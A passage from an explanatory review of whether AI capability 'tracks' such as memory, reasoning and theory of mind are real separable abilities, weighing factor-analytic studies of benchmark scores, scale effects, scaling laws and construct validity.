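Most of these researchers make the weaker claim. Burnell and colleagues say they wanted a practical framework, not the definitive account of cognition. The ADeLe Team goes further, saying that the initial choice of scales matters little as long as researchers then check which ones predict results. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on the evidence for CHC theory, but that evidence is about people. Chollet, however, needs one distinction to be real, the one between having skills and being able to acquire them.

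Frameworks can also differ without conflicting. The OECD's scale for knowledge, learning and memory could be combining faculties that DeepMind lists separately. The frameworks are more likely to conflict over theory of mind. If it is a form of reasoning, training that improves reasoning in general should also improve it. In the ADeLe profiles it did, which favours the "Definition of AGI", where theory of mind is placed under reasoning.

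The evidence is thin, however, because only about 300 questions went into that scale, and at least one of them hardly seems to be about minds. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) include a multiple-choice question about a celebrity facing gossip in the supplementary material to the *Nature* version of their paper. If she stays silent, the public will believe the rumours, and if she denies them, they will spread faster. The test-taker has to say what follows. The human raters and GPT-4o both rated this question level 5 for modelling other minds, but a model can answer it by noticing that both options end badly for her. Stronger logic would therefore raise a model's score for theory of mind even if it understood people no better.

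Prediction offers another way to compare divisions. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the same questions under two other schemes. Bloom's taxonomy is a classification that teachers use, with six levels from recalling facts to evaluating ideas. Miller and Tang's scheme lists six things that people ask AI to do, such as summarising and reviewing work. They also tried a single rating of how difficult GPT-4o thought each question was, from 1 to 5. These are the average AUROCs:

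| Information given to the predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 19 ADeLe numbers | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The six most useful of them | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| One overall difficulty rating | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Bloom's taxonomy | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Miller and Tang's scheme | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

ADeLe predicts much better than both other schemes, so the choice of division affects prediction, at least when the schemes differ this much. But this is a weak test, because neither of the others was designed to predict when an AI system will fail. A more useful comparison would have the same model rate the same questions for DeepMind's ten faculties and for the CHC abilities.

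The other rows suggest caution about treating the scales as real divisions in ability. Six numbers predict about as well as 19, so good predictions don't show that all 18 scales are separate abilities. The most useful numbers also differ between families of models. On new benchmarks, a single difficulty rating achieves about four-fifths of ADeLe's improvement over guessing, so a developer who only wants to predict whether a model will fail could do fairly well without tracks. The scales are more valuable for suggesting why it will fail. If a question requires level 4 in logic and the model's ability there is 2, the developer knows to work on logic.

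Researchers can also try to derive the division from correlations among models' scores. That approach has its own problems and has so far produced far fewer tracks than any of these lists.

### Should the tracks come from human psychology?

Tracks based on human abilities have several advantages. Psychologists have spent more than a century studying which test scores correlate in people, and nobody has comparable evidence for categories invented for AI. Human categories also make it possible to give people and systems the same tasks. The OECD adds that human abilities change little over time, so a scale tied to them stays useful as benchmarks are replaced. Employers also designed most jobs around what people can do, so it is easy to see how a weakness in planning or memory would matter in practice.

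The main objection is that AI systems may have abilities that people lack. Burnell and colleagues give two examples, perceiving the world by lidar (measuring distances with a laser) and generating images directly. They are certain that systems will develop more abilities that don't fit their taxonomy. People read by sight or touch, whereas a language model receives text as ready-made chunks of characters. The model therefore doesn't have to recognise letters, but this also helps explain why models have had trouble with spelling. Because of this difference, DeepMind's framework treats text as a separate kind of perception, with no direct human equivalent.

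AI systems can also have weaknesses that people don't have. At the same reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 fell from 98.6% to 62.7% when it could keep only the notes it chose to write. A person playing a game doesn't lose every unwritten thought between moves, so no human test battery has a track for this. A tester using human categories might wrongly attribute the lower score to poor planning or poor learning.

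Testers can keep the human categories and add to them. Zhou and colleagues add atypicality, which matters much more for a system trained on a large part of the internet than for a person. Testers could also add lost reasoning by running each task under both conditions and reporting the difference next to the other tracks.

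## Do the tracks vary independently across AI models?

Researchers can check a division into tracks much as Spearman and Thurstone did with people, by treating each model as a test-taker and looking at which scores rise and fall together. If memory and reasoning are separate abilities in models, some models should be strong at one and weak at the other. If every model has nearly the same rank on both, the second score adds little to the comparison.

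Tracks can correlate perfectly across models even when every model has a jagged profile. For example, if three models score 90, 80 and 70 in mathematics and 30, 20 and 10 in memory, each model's memory score is exactly 60 points below its mathematics score. Users would still want to see both scores, because they need to know that the memory is poor. *AwarenessBench* found marked variation across functions within each model, but those functions could still correlate strongly across models.

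### Four studies of ordinary benchmarks

Burnell, Hao and colleagues believed their 2023 paper, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, was the first study of this kind. Burnell later became the first author of DeepMind's framework. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) used a much larger sample from a public leaderboard. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed newer and harder benchmarks. Also in 2026, Krakauer studied how the correlations changed over time.

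| Study | Models | Tests | Average correlation | Variance accounted for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 0.56 | 82% by three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 0.73 | 65.6% by a general factor |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | About 0.75 (implied by the loadings) | 75% by one factor |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 0.82 (on a wider set of eight tests) | 90% by the first principal component |

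The percentages come from different methods, so small differences between them mean little. But all four figures for AI are higher than the average correlation between human ability tests, which is about 0.45 to 0.50 according to Ilić and Gignac.

### Three factors or one?

The 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues looks like an exception because it found three factors in scores from HELM, a large collection of language tasks. They named the factors comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. None of the track frameworks tests language modelling, which here means predicting the next piece of a text.

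Three factors are compatible with a strong general factor, because the three can correlate with each other. Comprehension correlated with reasoning at 0.51 and with language modelling at 0.43. The 27 tests had an average correlation of 0.56, so the first principal component must account for at least (1 + 26 × 0.56)/27, or about 58%, of the variance. This minimum is near the top of the 40–60% range for people.

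The study's best evidence for separate abilities comes from instruction tuning, which is training a model to follow instructions. Models with this training tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at language modelling (−0.50), and a single general ability couldn't produce both results.

But the reasoning factor depends heavily on two models. Two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT scored 3.58 and 3.11 standard deviations above the average for reasoning, and the next best model scored 1.04. These two account for about 78% of the variance in reasoning scores across all 29 models. The factor may therefore mostly reflect whatever OpenAI did differently with those two models. The three-factor model also fitted the data poorly. A second, Bayesian analysis produced much the same factors, but it used the same 29 models, so it couldn't remove the dependence on those two.

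The tasks did not always group by the ability that a cognitive scientist had beforehand labelled them as testing. TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, was labelled "domain knowledge" but had one of the highest loadings on the reasoning factor. A deductive reasoning task, bAbI, had a loading of only 0.40 on that factor and a slightly higher one on comprehension.

### A direct attempt to find the CHC abilities

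Ilić and Gignac came closer to testing the division that the "Definition of AGI" uses. They grouped their 12 tests under four of the CHC broad abilities (fluid reasoning, domain knowledge, reading and writing, and quantitative knowledge), then checked whether the scores fitted a model with those four abilities below a general factor. The model failed because it produced negative variances, which are impossible. They settled on a general factor plus one narrower factor that combined knowledge with reading.

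The correlations between tests show why the four abilities didn't appear. HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a scene, was supposed to measure fluid reasoning. It correlated at only 0.45 and 0.58 with the other two tests of fluid reasoning, but at 0.95 with WinoGrande, a reading test. The three knowledge tests covered subjects as different as ethics and medicine, yet they correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99, so for comparing these models, all three gave little more information than one.

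The lowest correlation in the table, 0.35, was between two sets of questions from the same elementary mathematics exam. Ilić and Gignac had put one set under fluid reasoning and the other under quantitative knowledge. Luck probably weakened the correlation, because the median scores were only 31% and 29% on four-option questions, where guessing gets 25%. The low correlation is therefore weak evidence for the division.

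Part of the gap between AI and human correlations also comes from the tests. A model can answer thousands of questions without getting tired, so its scores are more reliable, and more reliable scores correlate more strongly. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell from 0.73 to 0.63. None of the 12 tests measured spatial ability, and a narrow set of tests tends to produce a stronger general factor. Still, even the verbal parts of the Wechsler intelligence scales correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60 in people.

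A bigger concern is that some models in the sample may have been near-copies of others. The leaderboard listed 3,862 models, many of them slight variations on each other. Ilić and Gignac reduced these to 591, in part by removing models with similar names and the same size. Two larger samples gave very similar results, but a model with a new name may still be a light modification of an old one, so the 591 models provide less evidence than 591 unrelated people would.

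### What remains after the general factor

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied more than 4,000 models from a later version of the same leaderboard, using answers to individual questions from six benchmarks. Of the six structures they compared, the one that treated the benchmarks as unrelated abilities fitted worst. They preferred one with a strong general factor and a smaller separate factor for each benchmark.

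Those smaller factors may only partly match the specific abilities that the benchmarks are named after. Hardy and colleagues assigned the questions to benchmarks at random and fitted the structures again, and the more flexible structures could still fit well. A benchmark's name therefore only partly explains which questions go together once the general factor is removed.

Hardy and colleagues did find signs that training can move abilities in different directions. After accounting for the general factor, models set up to follow instructions in a chat scored much higher on the instruction-following factor and lower on the factor for MuSR, a test of reasoning through long stories. But the effect on MuSR varied a lot, and the 2023 study had found that instruction tuning went with better reasoning. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because only Hardy and colleagues removed the general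 factor first, but it is too early to conclude that improving one ability must weaken the other.

Two abilities can also be statistically distinct without being different enough to matter much. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) separated the exam's science and technology subjects from the rest and found that the two underlying abilities correlated at 0.965. Treating them as separate predicted unseen answers better than treating them as one, so the distinction seems real. But that correlation means they share about 93% of their variance, so few users would gain much from separate scores.

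A general factor still appears on harder benchmarks. Haznitrama and colleagues analysed ten, covering science, coding, contest mathematics, long documents, following instructions and using tools. Parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it is larger than those that appear in random data, kept just one. Loadings on this factor ranged from 0.768 for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions, to 0.943 for the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond. Squaring a loading gives the share of variance the factor explains, so it explained at least 59% of the variance in each benchmark's scores.

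### How many dimensions are there?

Krakauer's dataset covers 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 and 14 benchmarks, but more than half of the scores are missing. Only 19 models have scores on all five core benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, GPQA Diamond, MATH (competition problems), and HumanEval (coding).

Principal component analysis of five tests produces five components. Each has an eigenvalue, which measures how much variance the component accounts for, in units of one test's variance. The eigenvalues therefore add up to about five. Krakauer's were 4.50, 0.35, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.03. The first component accounts for 4.50/5, or 90%, of the total variance.

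The effective dimension turns all five eigenvalues into one number. It is the square of their sum, divided by the sum of their squares. If the tests were completely unrelated, every eigenvalue would be 1 and the effective dimension would be 25/5 = 5. If they all ranked models identically, the first eigenvalue would be 5 and the rest zero, giving 25/25 = 1. For the real scores it is

5.03² / (4.50² + 0.35² + 0.10² + 0.05² + 0.03²) = 25.30 / 20.39 = 1.24.

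The five benchmarks thus measure little more than one dimension of difference among these models. For comparison, five human tests that all correlated with one another at 0.5 would have eigenvalues of 3, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and an effective dimension of 2.5.

The result depends on which tests and models are included. Adding MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, leaves only nine of the 19 models with complete scores, and the first component's share drops to 62%. Coding and MMLU-Pro scores are almost uncorrelated (0.04). It isn't clear how much of the drop in the first component's share comes from the new test and how much from losing ten models.

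### Did the general factor weaken?

Krakauer argues that the general factor grew stronger until early 2024 and then weakened as labs began to specialise. The evidence is a separate analysis of the models from each of four periods, using the core benchmarks without GPQA Diamond.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
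| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The last period began with reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. Krakauer interprets the data as showing that models then began to differ along a second dimension, which separates those that search deeply for an answer from those that mostly recall what they learned in training. This is plausible, since extra reasoning time should help more with competition mathematics than with factual questions.

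Four models are far too few to show whether the tracks vary independently, as Krakauer acknowledges. When the scores of seven models on four tests were shuffled at random, the first component reached 64% of the variance in about one shuffle in 20. With four models, chance would produce such a figure more often. The 64% is therefore compatible with a strong general factor, a weak one or none.

The earlier decline has better support. The first component fell from 92% to 77% between the second and third periods, based on all five core benchmarks and seven models in each period. However, this happened before the reasoning models arrived, so they can't have caused it.

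The correlations could also have fallen without any specialisation, because the models in the sample became more alike in overall ability. Suppose a model's score on each test is its general level plus a specific part, and the specific parts are unrelated and have a variance of 1. If the general levels have a variance of 9, any two tests correlate at 9/10, or 0.90. If the standard deviation of the general levels halves, their variance falls to 2.25 and the correlation to 2.25/3.25, or 0.69. This is close to the drop in the table, even though the specific parts haven't changed. Something similar could easily have happened in 2024, when several labs had models of similar strength and scores on the older benchmarks were approaching the maximum.

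The general factor also looks much steadier when the periods are combined. As Krakauer added models in order of release, the first component on four benchmarks always explained more than 90% of the variance, ending at 93.3%. Adding GPQA Diamond reportedly raised the effective dimension from 1.3 to 1.9 as the reasoning models joined, but that is hard to reconcile with the value of 1.2 for all 19 models together.

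### Removing the effect of time

Newer models are better at nearly everything, and this alone could make all the correlations between tracks positive. A sample of one weak model from 2020 and one strong model from 2025 would show a perfect correlation between poetry and chemistry scores, even if the two abilities were unrelated.

To remove this effect, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only each model's distance from the line. A positive distance means the model scored well for its release date. Time accounted for 47% of the variance in GSM8K scores and 72% in GPQA Diamond scores, so removing its effect was a severe test.

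All ten correlations on the core benchmarks stayed positive, with an average of 0.71. The weakest, between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond, was 0.47. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, but it was still the only component larger than chance would produce. A model that did well for its date on one benchmark usually did well for its date on the others. Some of the effect of time may remain because progress doesn't follow a straight line, but it is unlikely to explain correlations this strong.

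Krakauer also removed the first component itself from the original scores. Seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. Krakauer concludes that beneath the general factor, improving one ability comes at the expense of another. But most of this pattern follows from the arithmetic. The five benchmarks had nearly equal weights in the first component, so removing it makes each model's five leftover scores add up to about zero. Five quantities that always add up to zero and vary by similar amounts have an average correlation of −1/4, so the observed average is not evidence of a trade-off.

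Among the leftovers, MATH correlated with GPQA Diamond (0.59), and GSM8K with HumanEval (0.53). Difficult problems seem to form one cluster and routine step-by-step work another. These clusters don't match the tracks, since the "Definition of AGI" would put both MATH and GSM8K in its mathematics domain.

### Tests that look more like tracks

All of this evidence comes from ordinary text benchmarks, which mostly test knowledge, mathematics, coding and reading. The track frameworks also cover vision, attention, social understanding and several kinds of memory. Strong correlations among these benchmarks don't show that the other abilities also vary together.

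Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three tests that psychologists use on people: Raven's matrices, the Wisconsin card-sorting task, and a spatial working memory task in which the model searches boxes for hidden tokens without needlessly reopening any. Ten models took the tests in text and image versions. Their combined score correlated at 0.86 with their average on 11 standard benchmarks, which suggests that the tests mostly capture the same general factor as the benchmarks. But with only ten models, the 95% range for that correlation runs from about 0.50 to 0.97.

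The image version of Raven's matrices was the exception, with a correlation of 0.09. Qwen3-VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba, got 49% of these puzzles right, while GPT-5 got 28%. This is the clearest sign in these studies that a visual track could give users information that the usual benchmarks don't. But the data are compatible with a true correlation as high as 0.68.

Haznitrama and colleagues suggest that the image puzzles isolate abstract visual reasoning, because scores on them correlated at 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI-2, another visual puzzle test. Only six models had both scores, and Qwen3-VL, which scored highest on the image puzzles, was not among them. Without Gemini 3 Pro, which scored far above the others on ARC-AGI-2, the correlation in the published scores falls to about 0.65. The other two tests had weaker correlations, neither of them statistically significant. Spatial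 working memory correlated at 0.43 with a test of using information spread over a long conversation, and card sorting correlated at 0.24 with a test of switching tasks.

### CogBattery: do the groups predict anything?

*CogBattery*, by Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), is the closest thing to a factor study of a track framework. They gave 54 open-weight models text versions of 13 psychological tasks in five groups: working memory, cognitive control, episodic memory, social reasoning and metacognition. All five have counterparts in DeepMind's framework. The working memory group contained digit recall, the n-back task and a task that mixes checking equations with remembering letters.

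The general factor was much weaker here. The first principal component accounted for 39% of the variance, about the bottom of the human range. Parallel analysis also kept a second component, but that component changed considerably depending on which model families were in the sample. The two published eigenvalues put the effective dimension between 4 and 5, out of a possible 13. Most tasks gave highly reliable scores, so random error doesn't explain their weak correlations.

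Tasks within each of the five groups correlated no more strongly with each other than with tasks in other groups, so the way they varied doesn't support the tracks. For example, digit recall and n-back, both tests of working memory, correlated at 0.08 in the models and 0.32 in a sample of people.

Hou and colleagues also tested whether the groups help predict scores. They set aside one family of models at a time and predicted its score on each task from its general level on the other 12. Then they added its average on the other tasks in the same group as a second predictor. If working memory is a real ability in models, knowing how well a model does on two working memory tasks should help predict its score on the third. The extra information reduced the error by 3%, which was within the range expected by chance. Of all 600,600 ways of dividing the tasks into groups of the same sizes, about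 15% did at least as well.

A negative result like this could mean only that the method was too weak to detect groups. To check, Hou and colleagues simulated scores with groups about as strong as those in the human sample. In 97 of 100 simulations, no more than 5% of random groupings did as well as the true one, so the method would probably have detected groups that strong. The direct comparison between models and people is less certain, because it covers only five tasks and the difference in grouping was not statistically significant.

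The result has other limits. Hou and colleagues tested no closed models, and only three of their 54 models reason at length before answering. The lists and earlier letters usually stayed visible to the model, so the memory tasks didn't require it to remember much. In the metacognition group, 37 models placed the same bet every time, which left little variation to analyse. A better set of tasks might well reveal groups that this one missed.

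If two tasks from the same track barely correlate, a model's score for that track depends heavily on which task the tester chose. For example, a low "working memory" score from a single n-back test may show little more than a weakness at n-back.

### The missing study

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a factor analysis of the ten domains or the ten faculties. An analysis of the "Definition of AGI" domains isn't possible yet, because the project has published full scores for only two models. With two models, the correlation between any two domains is always 1 or −1, or undefined if both models have the same score in either domain. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero in long-term memory storage, so its correlation with every other domain is undefined until some model scores higher.

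Even 20 models would give only rough estimates of how the tracks correlate. If two tracks truly correlated at 0.5, a sample of that size could easily produce any value from 0.07 to 0.77, and ten tracks have 45 such correlations. A useful study would need many more models from different developers, and at least two or three different tasks per track. Without several tasks, nobody could tell whether a track was separate from the others or its test was just unusual.

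## Why do AI abilities rise together?

A model that scores well on one benchmark usually scores well on others too. At least five explanations could account for this:

- All the tests may require some shared capacity, as g-theory holds for people.
- Larger training runs may improve every ability, even if the abilities have nothing else in common.
- Later models may be better at everything because developers have learned to build better models.
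- Models may learn their abilities from much the same text.
- Developers may all work on the same list of tests because customers want models that can do everything.

Several of these explanations could be true at once. For example, shared text matters mainly in combination with scale. If the web contains chemistry and poetry in roughly fixed proportions, a model that trains on more of it will improve at both, so scores in the two subjects will correlate even if learning one doesn't help with the other.

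Release dates clearly affect how strongly AI abilities correlate. The research group Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. Benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, correlated almost as strongly (0.68) as those from the same category (0.79). But some of the benchmarks include models from 2019 to 2025, and Epoch AI notes that models separated by years differ on almost any task. Correlations can be weaker between benchmarks that cover only recent models. Still, release dates can't be the whole explanation, because Krakauer's correlations stayed high after the trend over time was removed.

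### How scale alone makes a general factor

The example of models becoming more alike in their general level also holds if that level is only scale. Each test score still includes its own part, which has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to scale or to the other tests. If scale has a variance of V across the models, any two tests correlate at V/(V + 1). If ten such tests all correlate with each other at r, the first principal component accounts for (1 + 9r)/10 of the variance.

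| Variance of scale | Correlation between two tests | First component, ten tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 0.90 | 91% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 40% |

The rows differ only in the range of models they include. The top row is like a leaderboard that mixes tiny models with enormous ones, while the bottom row is like a group of similar-sized models. The same ten tracks can therefore look like one ability in a wide sample and several abilities in a narrow one.

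This doesn't rule out a shared capacity. If scale improved a single capacity that raised every score, the correlations would be the same.

### Kearns: separating size from ability

Kearns argues that factor studies of AI have mostly measured model size. Size affects nearly every score and varies enormously between models, but factor analysis has no variable for it, so the largest factor reflects size. People have no known design setting with a comparable effect, so psychologists don't have this problem.

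Kearns tested the argument on 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public collection of results for open models. The scores came from 19 sets of multiple-choice questions in the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. The tasks include detecting sarcasm, naming a shape from the code that draws it, and tracking objects as people swap them. Model size, measured as the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), alone accounted for between 12% and 52% of the variance in scores, depending on the set.

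Removing the effect of model size weakened the correlations less than it should have if scale explains them. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the largest factor's eigenvalue fell by only a fifth. However, the number of parameters is a crude measure of scale because it ignores how much text a model was trained on, so some of the remaining correlation may also be due to scale.

Kearns's own proposal, the structured capabilities model, lets size inform abilities and abilities inform scores:

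ability = weight × log(size) + a part that size doesn't explain

score = sum of (loading × ability) + error specific to the test

An ordinary factor model has the second line but no variable for size. Kearns also assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve that starts at the score a model would get by guessing. To straighten the curve, Kearns replaces each score with a quantity based on log[(score − guessing rate)/(1 − score)]. If each question has two options, scores of 75%, 90% and 99% become 0, 1.4 and 3.9, so the step from 90% to 99% counts for more than the step from 75% to 90%.

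In the ordinary factor model, fitted to the raw scores, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was an illusion created by size, and that the "artificial general ability" Ilić and Gignac reported is best explained the same way.

The thesis's results don't support this conclusion well. Kearns also fitted a version that straightened the curves but left out size, and its three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%. Straightening the curves therefore split the dominant factor, and adding size made almost no difference. All three factors also rise with size, so a general factor could still exist above them.

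Adding size to the statistical model also had mixed effects on fit. The model reproduced the observed correlations slightly less well, but improved on two indices that balance fit against complexity. This improvement mainly shows that size helps predict abilities, which both sides already accept.

Kearns then compared the structured model with observational scaling laws, a rival method that extracts abilities by principal component analysis. Each method estimated the AI models' abilities from 18 of the 19 question sets. It then used the lowest 80% of scores on the remaining set to learn how those abilities related to performance, and predicted the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for the rival and 3.56 for a prediction from model size alone. The structured model did better than the rival on 12 of the 19 sets, but its advantage was not statistically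 significant (p = 0.64). About 70% of that advantage came from a single set, which asks when a person could have been at a particular place.

As models grow, counting and simple parsing improve first, followed by tasks such as recognising sarcasm. Keeping track of a situation over many steps comes last, mostly in the largest models. These may be three separate abilities that all depend on scale, or three levels of difficulty within one ability.

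Hardy and colleagues used the same leaderboard but reached a different conclusion about the general factor. When they let size and training methods influence the factors, the general factor remained and rose strongly and consistently with size. The factor for following instructions had almost no relationship with size, while knowledge improved with size beyond what the improvement in general ability explained. The general factor can therefore be closely tied to size even if the tests also measure other things.

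### Observational scaling laws: the same abilities at different prices

Developers use scaling laws to predict how a model will improve with more training compute, the total number of calculations in training. A common estimate of compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (chunks of text) in the training data. Developing a scaling law usually requires training several versions of one model at different sizes, which is expensive. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) used existing models instead.

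"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" analyzes benchmark scores for 77 models from 21 families. One family, for example, is the different sizes of Meta's Llama 2. The first principal component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance in scores, and the first three together for about 97%. The paper interprets these three as general ability, reasoning and programming. Within each family, the general component rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of compute.

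Their central hypothesis is that all families share the same few abilities and differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into them. For each family,

ability = efficiency × log(compute) + starting level

and an S-shaped function of the abilities then predicts the score on a new task. This lets them express a model's ability as the amount of compute a Llama 2 model would need to match it.

Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves on 47 weaker models and tested them on 30 stronger ones, and the predictions were good. The team could often predict when a model would become good at tasks such as unscrambling words, an ability that other researchers had described as appearing suddenly at large scale. They also predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from the scores of much weaker models.

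Kearns objects that the first component is again mostly a proxy for model size. Kearns also points out that principal component analysis has no separate term for a test's quirks, so an oddly worded test can distort the ability estimates. Neither objection matters much for predicting scores. But accurate prediction doesn't show why abilities rise together, since a single capacity and a dozen separate abilities that all improve with compute would both produce smooth curves.

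Some model families get better results than others from the same amount of compute, so data and training methods must matter too. A family can also use compute more efficiently for some abilities than for others. One trained mainly on code, for example, could gain more in programming than in general ability.

### Models with the same ancestor

Most models on public leaderboards are modified versions of a few base models. If a base model is good at both mathematics and history, its descendants will usually be good at both, and the two scores will correlate even if no later training improved both. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares models only with others built from the same base.

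They first looked for independent influences on the scores within each of these groups. They then searched for an order of abilities that fitted several groups, in which changing an earlier ability could affect later ones but not the reverse. The result was a chain from general problem solving to following instructions to advanced mathematics. On this account, abilities rise together partly because some are built on others. For example, a model that misreads what a mathematics question asks for will get it wrong even if it can do the calculation.

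The chain fits only a narrow set of models. Of the eight most common base models, Jin and colleagues dropped three with clearly different patterns of scores, and the chain fitted best after they dropped a fourth. The remaining four were two Llama and two Qwen models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The order of the abilities is also a hypothesis about cause and effect based mostly on observed scores, so it needs to be tested with direct experiments.

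### A dimension on which Claude models stand apart

If developers' choices matter, models from different companies should differ in more than overall ability. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports some evidence that they do. In its principal component analysis of recent benchmarks, a general component accounted for about half the variance, and the size of a second component was only borderline significant.

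Models that scored high on the second component tended to do better at using computers and completing office tasks, and worse at vision and very hard mathematics. The component was named "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all Anthropic's Claude models, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the pattern may have changed since. Epoch AI also estimated many missing scores from similar models, which could have strengthened or weakened the pattern.

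The post uses this result to compare two worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, and developers can only make that ability better or worse. In the "contingent" world, each ability requires separate work, but developers do all of it because customers want all of the results. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

The second component is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents didn't bring an equal advantage in mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is further evidence, since it would be less necessary if improving one ability improved everything else. But the strong predictions from observational scaling laws show that broad training improves many abilities at once. General training probably raises most abilities, while specialised training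 adds to some of them.

A better test would be an uncontaminated benchmark for an unusual task that no developer had prepared for. If scores on it still followed the general component, that would favour the deep world. But outsiders don't know what the training data contained, so they can't easily tell what is unusual for a model.

### Achievement or intelligence?

Ilić and Gignac called their factor "artificial general ability" because they weren't sure it should be called intelligence. They think intelligence involves solving new problems, whereas a language model may have trained on many questions like the ones in the test. High scores on everything could then show achievement, as with a student who has studied every subject. They leave the question open, but cite a 2024 paper in which Gignac and Szodorai argue that current models may provide more evidence of achievement than of intelligence.

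After IBM's Watson beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, the psychologist Detterman proposed testing computers with new IQ tests written by experts. In the easier version of the challenge, programmers could supply data and algorithms after seeing the tests. In the harder version, the computer would have to organise the information itself, using only what its programmers had already given it. Ilić and Gignac suggest that modern models have met the harder challenge to some extent, but note that they often fail to apply what they have learned to new situations.

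The achievement interpretation is plausible for the study's tests. Most of the 12 came from a public exam on school and professional subjects, and none was a good test of solving unfamiliar problems. The interpretation is less convincing for the best models of 2026, since GPT-6 Astra can learn games it has never seen. The distinction is also less clear in people than the argument suggests. In McGrew's data, verbal knowledge, which people have to learn, was slightly more closely related to g than reasoning was.

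A general factor can't settle the question, because it would appear in either case. If some models had been trained on more material than others in every subject, their scores would rise together even if none of them were good at new problems.

Gignac and Szodorai also propose treating AGI as the presence of positive correlations between abilities rather than as a human level of ability. Oddly, this means a group of weak models could show AGI but a single extremely capable model could not, because measuring a correlation requires several models.

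### Changing one ability at a time

AI abilities that correlate strongly may still be separable. People with strong arms tend to have strong legs, but someone can train only their arms or break only a leg. Researchers can check whether AI abilities are separable by trying to change just one of them.

Jin and colleagues trained four base models on IFEval, a test of whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit. These are the scores before and after, in percent:

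| Base model | Following instructions | Competition mathematics | Varied reasoning tasks | Knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 → 50 | 5 → 5 | 46 → 49 | 33 → 33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33 → 50 | 23 → 28 | 54 → 55 | 44 → 44 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36 → 55 | 29 → 32 | 61 → 63 | 53 → 52 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16 → 63 | 13 → 12 | 53 → 52 | 41 → 40 |

Instruction-following scores improved by 17 to 47 points, while no other score in the table changed by more than five. Mathematics improved slightly in the two Qwen models, which weakly supports the proposed chain of abilities. The training used IFEval itself, so some of the large gains may come from familiarity with the test rather than a broader ability to follow instructions.

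Broader training can move scores in opposite directions. Versions of Qwen2.5-14B tuned to follow instructions averaged 55% in competition mathematics, compared with 29% for the base model. But they scored lower than the base model on graduate-level science questions (32% versus 40%) and knowledge (49% versus 53%). Jin and colleagues also note that training a model specifically on mathematics often makes it worse at other tasks.

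When scores on different tracks are strongly correlated, a tester can predict a model's score on one track from its scores on the others, but the prediction can fail for a model trained in an unusual way. A developer who relied on a high reasoning score and skipped the memory test could miss a serious weakness.

Damage can also show that two abilities are separable, as brain damage has in patients. Kearns suggests a similar experiment on AI models, in which researchers would interfere with the internal circuits linked to an ability. If planning and theory of mind each stayed intact when researchers disabled the circuits for the other, the two would be separable even if their scores correlated at 0.95 across models.

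## Does a track score measure the ability it is named after?

Even if planning is a separate ability in AI models, a test called "planning" may measure something else, such as how reliably a model writes a long answer without slips. Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for how well a score supports claims about the ability it is named after. Construct validity is low if a model could easily get the same score for unrelated reasons.

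No single check settles the matter. Most of the useful ones answer one of these questions:

| Question | Psychologists' term | Applied to working memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do the test items cover the ability? | Content validity | Lists of words alone leave out images and sounds |
| Do different tests of the ability agree? | Convergent validity | Models that are good at digit recall should be good at n-back |
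| Do they agree more with each other than with tests of other abilities? | Discriminant validity | Digit recall should correlate more with n-back than with vocabulary |
| Does the score predict anything outside the test? | Predictive validity | High scorers should lose track of fewer instructions in real work |
| Does the test work the same way for people and for models? | Measurement invariance | A person must hold the digits in mind, but a model may be able to reread them |

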